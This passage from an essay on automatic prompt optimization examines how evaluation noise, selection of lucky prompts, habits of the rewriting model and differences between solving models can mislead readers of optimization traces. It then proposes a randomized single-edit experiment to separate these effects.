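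These 17 changes split 9 to 8, as evenly as 17 can, so they are no evidence that the new prompt is better. They may still show that the wording affects the model's answers to particular questions.

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, counted such changes in nine configurations of five benchmarks and two solving models. In five of the nine, the number of changed outcomes was at least five times the net change.

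| Benchmark and solving model | Became right | Became wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay law, GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Hearsay law, GPT-4.1 Mini | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| Competition mathematics, GPT-4.1 Mini | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Format rules, GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Six academic subjects, GPT-4o-mini | 31 | 23 | +8 |

A model can answer the same question differently on a second run, so some outcomes would change even if the prompt stayed the same. When Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on the 42 format-rule questions, one outcome changed. Ten changed after optimization that began from a different prompt, which suggests that the new wording caused most of those ten changes. Mitra and Mahmud did not report a similar rerun for the hearsay questions.

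The hearsay trace for GPT-4o-mini also shows that a rising score can be misleading. Accuracy on the 25 validation questions went from 68 per cent to 44, then 72, then 80. Mitra and Mahmud's tool builds on each revision whatever its score, so it kept the first one, which an optimizer that rejected lower-scoring revisions would have dropped. The final prompt gained 12 points on validation but lost 2 on the test questions. Across the 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on the test.

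With item-level records, researchers can examine which questions an edit affects, but the records alone don't separate the effects of changes made in the same edit. In Mitra and Mahmud's runs, the first revision changed on average 4.3 of the prompt's five sections, and later revisions changed 1.3 on average.

### Noise in a small evaluation set

If a prompt's true accuracy is 70 per cent, its measured accuracy on 25 questions has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. An optimizer that keeps the highest-scoring of many prompts will therefore tend to keep prompts that scored well partly by luck.

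Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured how much luck alone can contribute to the best prompt's apparent gain. They tested 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments, measuring accuracy on whichever group of comments the model handled worst. The best prompt scored 1.9 points higher than the starting prompt. If none of the 36 had been truly better than the starting prompt, the best would still have scored 2.7 points higher on average, by chance. On another benchmark, the largest gain was greater than expected by chance, so selecting the luckiest prompt doesn't explain every improvement.

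More responses to each question reduce the noise. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, split the expected variance in the measured scores of $N$ prompts on one question into two parts:

$$\text{noise in the responses} = \frac{N-1}{N^2 M}\sum_{i} q_i(1-q_i)$$

$$\text{real differences between prompts} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} (q_i-\bar{q})^2$$

Here $q_i$ is the true success rate with prompt $i$, $\bar{q}$ is the average of these rates, and $M$ is the number of responses per prompt. For two prompts with success rates of 0.5 and 0.6 and ten responses each, the noise term is 0.01225 and the real term is 0.0025, so the noise term is almost five times as large. With 100 responses each, the noise term is about half as large as the real term.

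Gao and colleagues found that real differences between prompts outweighed noise on IFBench, a test of following format rules, while noise was larger on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. Their optimizer improved performance on IFBench but not on AIME. Adding more questions did not necessarily help on AIME, because a prompt that helped with one problem often hurt on another and the effects cancelled out.

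Small samples also limit what one can conclude from *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (Taneja, 2025). In that study, a search could shorten a prompt, add detail, reorder it or add examples. In the successful paths across five tasks, shortening appears four times, reordering and adding examples twice each, and adding detail never. Taneja concludes that "conciseness is key", but eight independent random choices among the four moves would leave out adding detail about 10 per cent of the time. Each task had only five development questions, so a single answer changed the score by 20 points. For some tasks, the grader was also instructed to reject answers more than three times as long as the expected one, which may have favoured short prompts.

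In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six optimizers three times each on four tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the solving model and 20 training questions per task. On the test questions, 49 per cent of the 72 runs scored below the unoptimized prompt. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noisy scores, overfitting and a lack of room for improvement on most tasks. The 49 per cent is an average over very different tasks. On one task, every optimizer's average score beat the unoptimized prompt, so the failure rate on the other three may have been as high as 65 per cent. The figure also does not apply to prompt optimization in general. For example, *MAS-PromptBench* reports that GEPA improved a single agent on all five of its tasks.

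The chess benchmark of Lesort and colleagues used more data, with 559 puzzles for training and 559 for testing. It tested 47 combinations of six optimizers and eight solving models, with three runs each. Without correction for multiple tests, 14 combinations significantly beat the unoptimized prompt, whereas chance would produce two or three. Noise is unlikely to explain all 14, although the tests for each model are not independent because they share the same three baseline runs. The largest gain was 7.57 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite.

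### Habits of the rewriting model

An edit may appear often in a trace simply because the rewriting model proposes it often. Suppose the model proposes 90 longer prompts, of which the optimizer accepts 10, and 10 shorter ones, of which it accepts 5. The optimizer has accepted twice as many longer prompts as shorter ones, even though each shorter prompt was over four times as likely to be accepted. A log that omits the rejected candidates would wrongly suggest that lengthening a prompt was more likely to succeed.

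Melcer and colleagues tested whether the rewriting model learns from the errors it is shown. They gave it wrong answers labelled as correct, so its feedback explained mistakes the solving model had not made. On science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators, the final prompts did not do significantly worse than those from accurate feedback. In the runs without a validation step, each comparison had about a 79 per cent chance of detecting a large drop, so the tests could have missed smaller ones. Asking the model to improve the prompt without showing it any questions also raised accuracy on the science questions and the arithmetic.

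Melcer and colleagues think that the gains usually come from general advice, such as reasoning step by step or avoiding "unknown" as an answer. If so, a log's written diagnosis of an error can be wrong and still lead to a better prompt. Feedback still seems to matter on some tasks, since leaving out the correct answers hurt performance on the logic puzzles when there was no validation step.

In the chess benchmark, Gemini 3.5 Flash did all the rewriting that used a separate model. Each optimizer's best prompts had a similar composition across solving models. GEPA wrote long chess instructions with formatting rules and a role for the model to play, while SIMBA, another optimizer, combined chess advice with examples. This similarity suggests that a prompt's composition depends more on the optimizer and its rewriting model than on the solving model. It also complicates Taneja's preference for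 short prompts. GEPA's winning prompts averaged between 2,109 and 3,626 characters, whereas the SIMBA prompts that produced the largest gain averaged 930.

The information given to the rewriting model also affects the path. Mitra and Mahmud continued ten runs from the same revised prompt, with the same solving model. In five of them, they told the rewriting model which answers its last edit had changed. Edits in those runs changed 3.1 answers per round on the questions used for feedback, compared with 5.2 in the other five. Test accuracy fell by more than 5 points in both groups, so changing fewer answers per round did not lead to a better prompt.

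### Sensitivities of the solving model

The clearest evidence about a solving model comes from prompts that different optimizers find independently. Zhang and colleagues compared six methods, and all six succeeded on only one task. It required the solving model, Claude Haiku, to judge answers against a rubric and give its result in JSON, a structured data format. Haiku could do this but wrote ordinary prose by default. The unoptimized prompt scored 68, and every method that scored at least 74 arrived at the same structure. This agreement suggests that the structure matters for this model and task, regardless of the optimizer. When Amazon Nova Lite was the solving model, only one of the six methods improved performance on the same task.

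Finished prompts can also be tested on other models. Lesort and colleagues tried 49 such transfers between chess models, and accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt written for Jev 1.13, a model that chooses from a list of legal moves, raised accuracy for all seven other models, so some of its advice seems to be general. The prompt behind Flash Lite's large gain lowered accuracy for five of the seven others.

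Marchenko and Somov found even stronger dependence on the model. Four prompts significantly improved Gemma 3 12B on the group it had initially handled worst, but none of these gains held on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B. The effects on both models differed significantly from those on Gemma. If the prompts were selected because of lucky scores on Gemma, their gains could shrink towards zero on other models, but this would not explain why some of the prompts did significant harm.

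These comparisons involve whole prompts. They show that models respond differently to the same text without identifying the sentence responsible.

### Applying single edits at random

Two studies have already done parts of a better experiment. Marchenko and Somov wrote eleven versions of a prompt that differed only in the rule for unsure cases. They used these to show that one optimized prompt improved toxicity detection in Amharic by more than a change in strictness could. Zhang and colleagues tested all 100 combinations of ten prompts for one agent and ten for another, so no optimizer decided which combinations to try. But their prompts differed in strategy, tone and structure at once.

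An experiment on single edits could work as follows:

1. Write the edits in advance, such as adding a request to show working, adding one "make sure to" sentence, or deleting a sentence. Include a paraphrase that keeps the meaning.
2. Take starting prompts from early, middle and late points in several real traces.
3. Make copies of each starting prompt and draw one edit at random for each copy. Leave some copies unchanged.
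4. Run all the copies on the same new questions, with several solving models.

When edits are assigned to copies of prompts at random, earlier failures don't affect which edit a copy receives. Each copy also receives only one edit, so the average difference in performance between copies with a given edit and unchanged copies estimates that edit's effect on those prompts. Giving some copies two edits would show whether the effect of one depends on the other.

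The same design can separate the influences on a trace:

| What changes | What stays the same | What a difference would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, in a repeated run | Prompt, questions and solving model | Noise in the responses |
| Wording, in a paraphrase | Meaning, questions and solving model | Sensitivity to any rewording |
| Solving model | Edits and questions | Sensitivities particular to a model |
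| Rewriting model | Starting prompts and feedback | Habits in the edits it proposes |

To test the last row, researchers would ask several rewriting models for single edits and record every proposal. They could also show a rewriting model another solver's mistakes, or false ones as Melcer and colleagues did. If its proposals hardly changed, they would depend more on the model's own tendencies than on the errors it was shown.

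The number of questions matters as much as the random draw. If an edit changes whether the answer is correct on 20 per cent of questions, the standard error of the accuracy difference on $n$ questions is roughly $\sqrt{0.2/n}$. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 6-point effect, the size of Gong and Wen's results on last_letters, a test needs about 440 questions, and for a 2-point effect it needs about 3,900. A conclusion about prompts in general would also need many starting prompts, because an edit that helps a one-line prompt may add nothing to a detailed one.

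Researchers could then compare the measured effects with the original traces. If an edit appears often among the accepted prompts but has no effect when assigned at random, it is probably common because the rewriting model tends to make it, because prompts containing it scored well by chance, or because it appeared alongside edits that helped.
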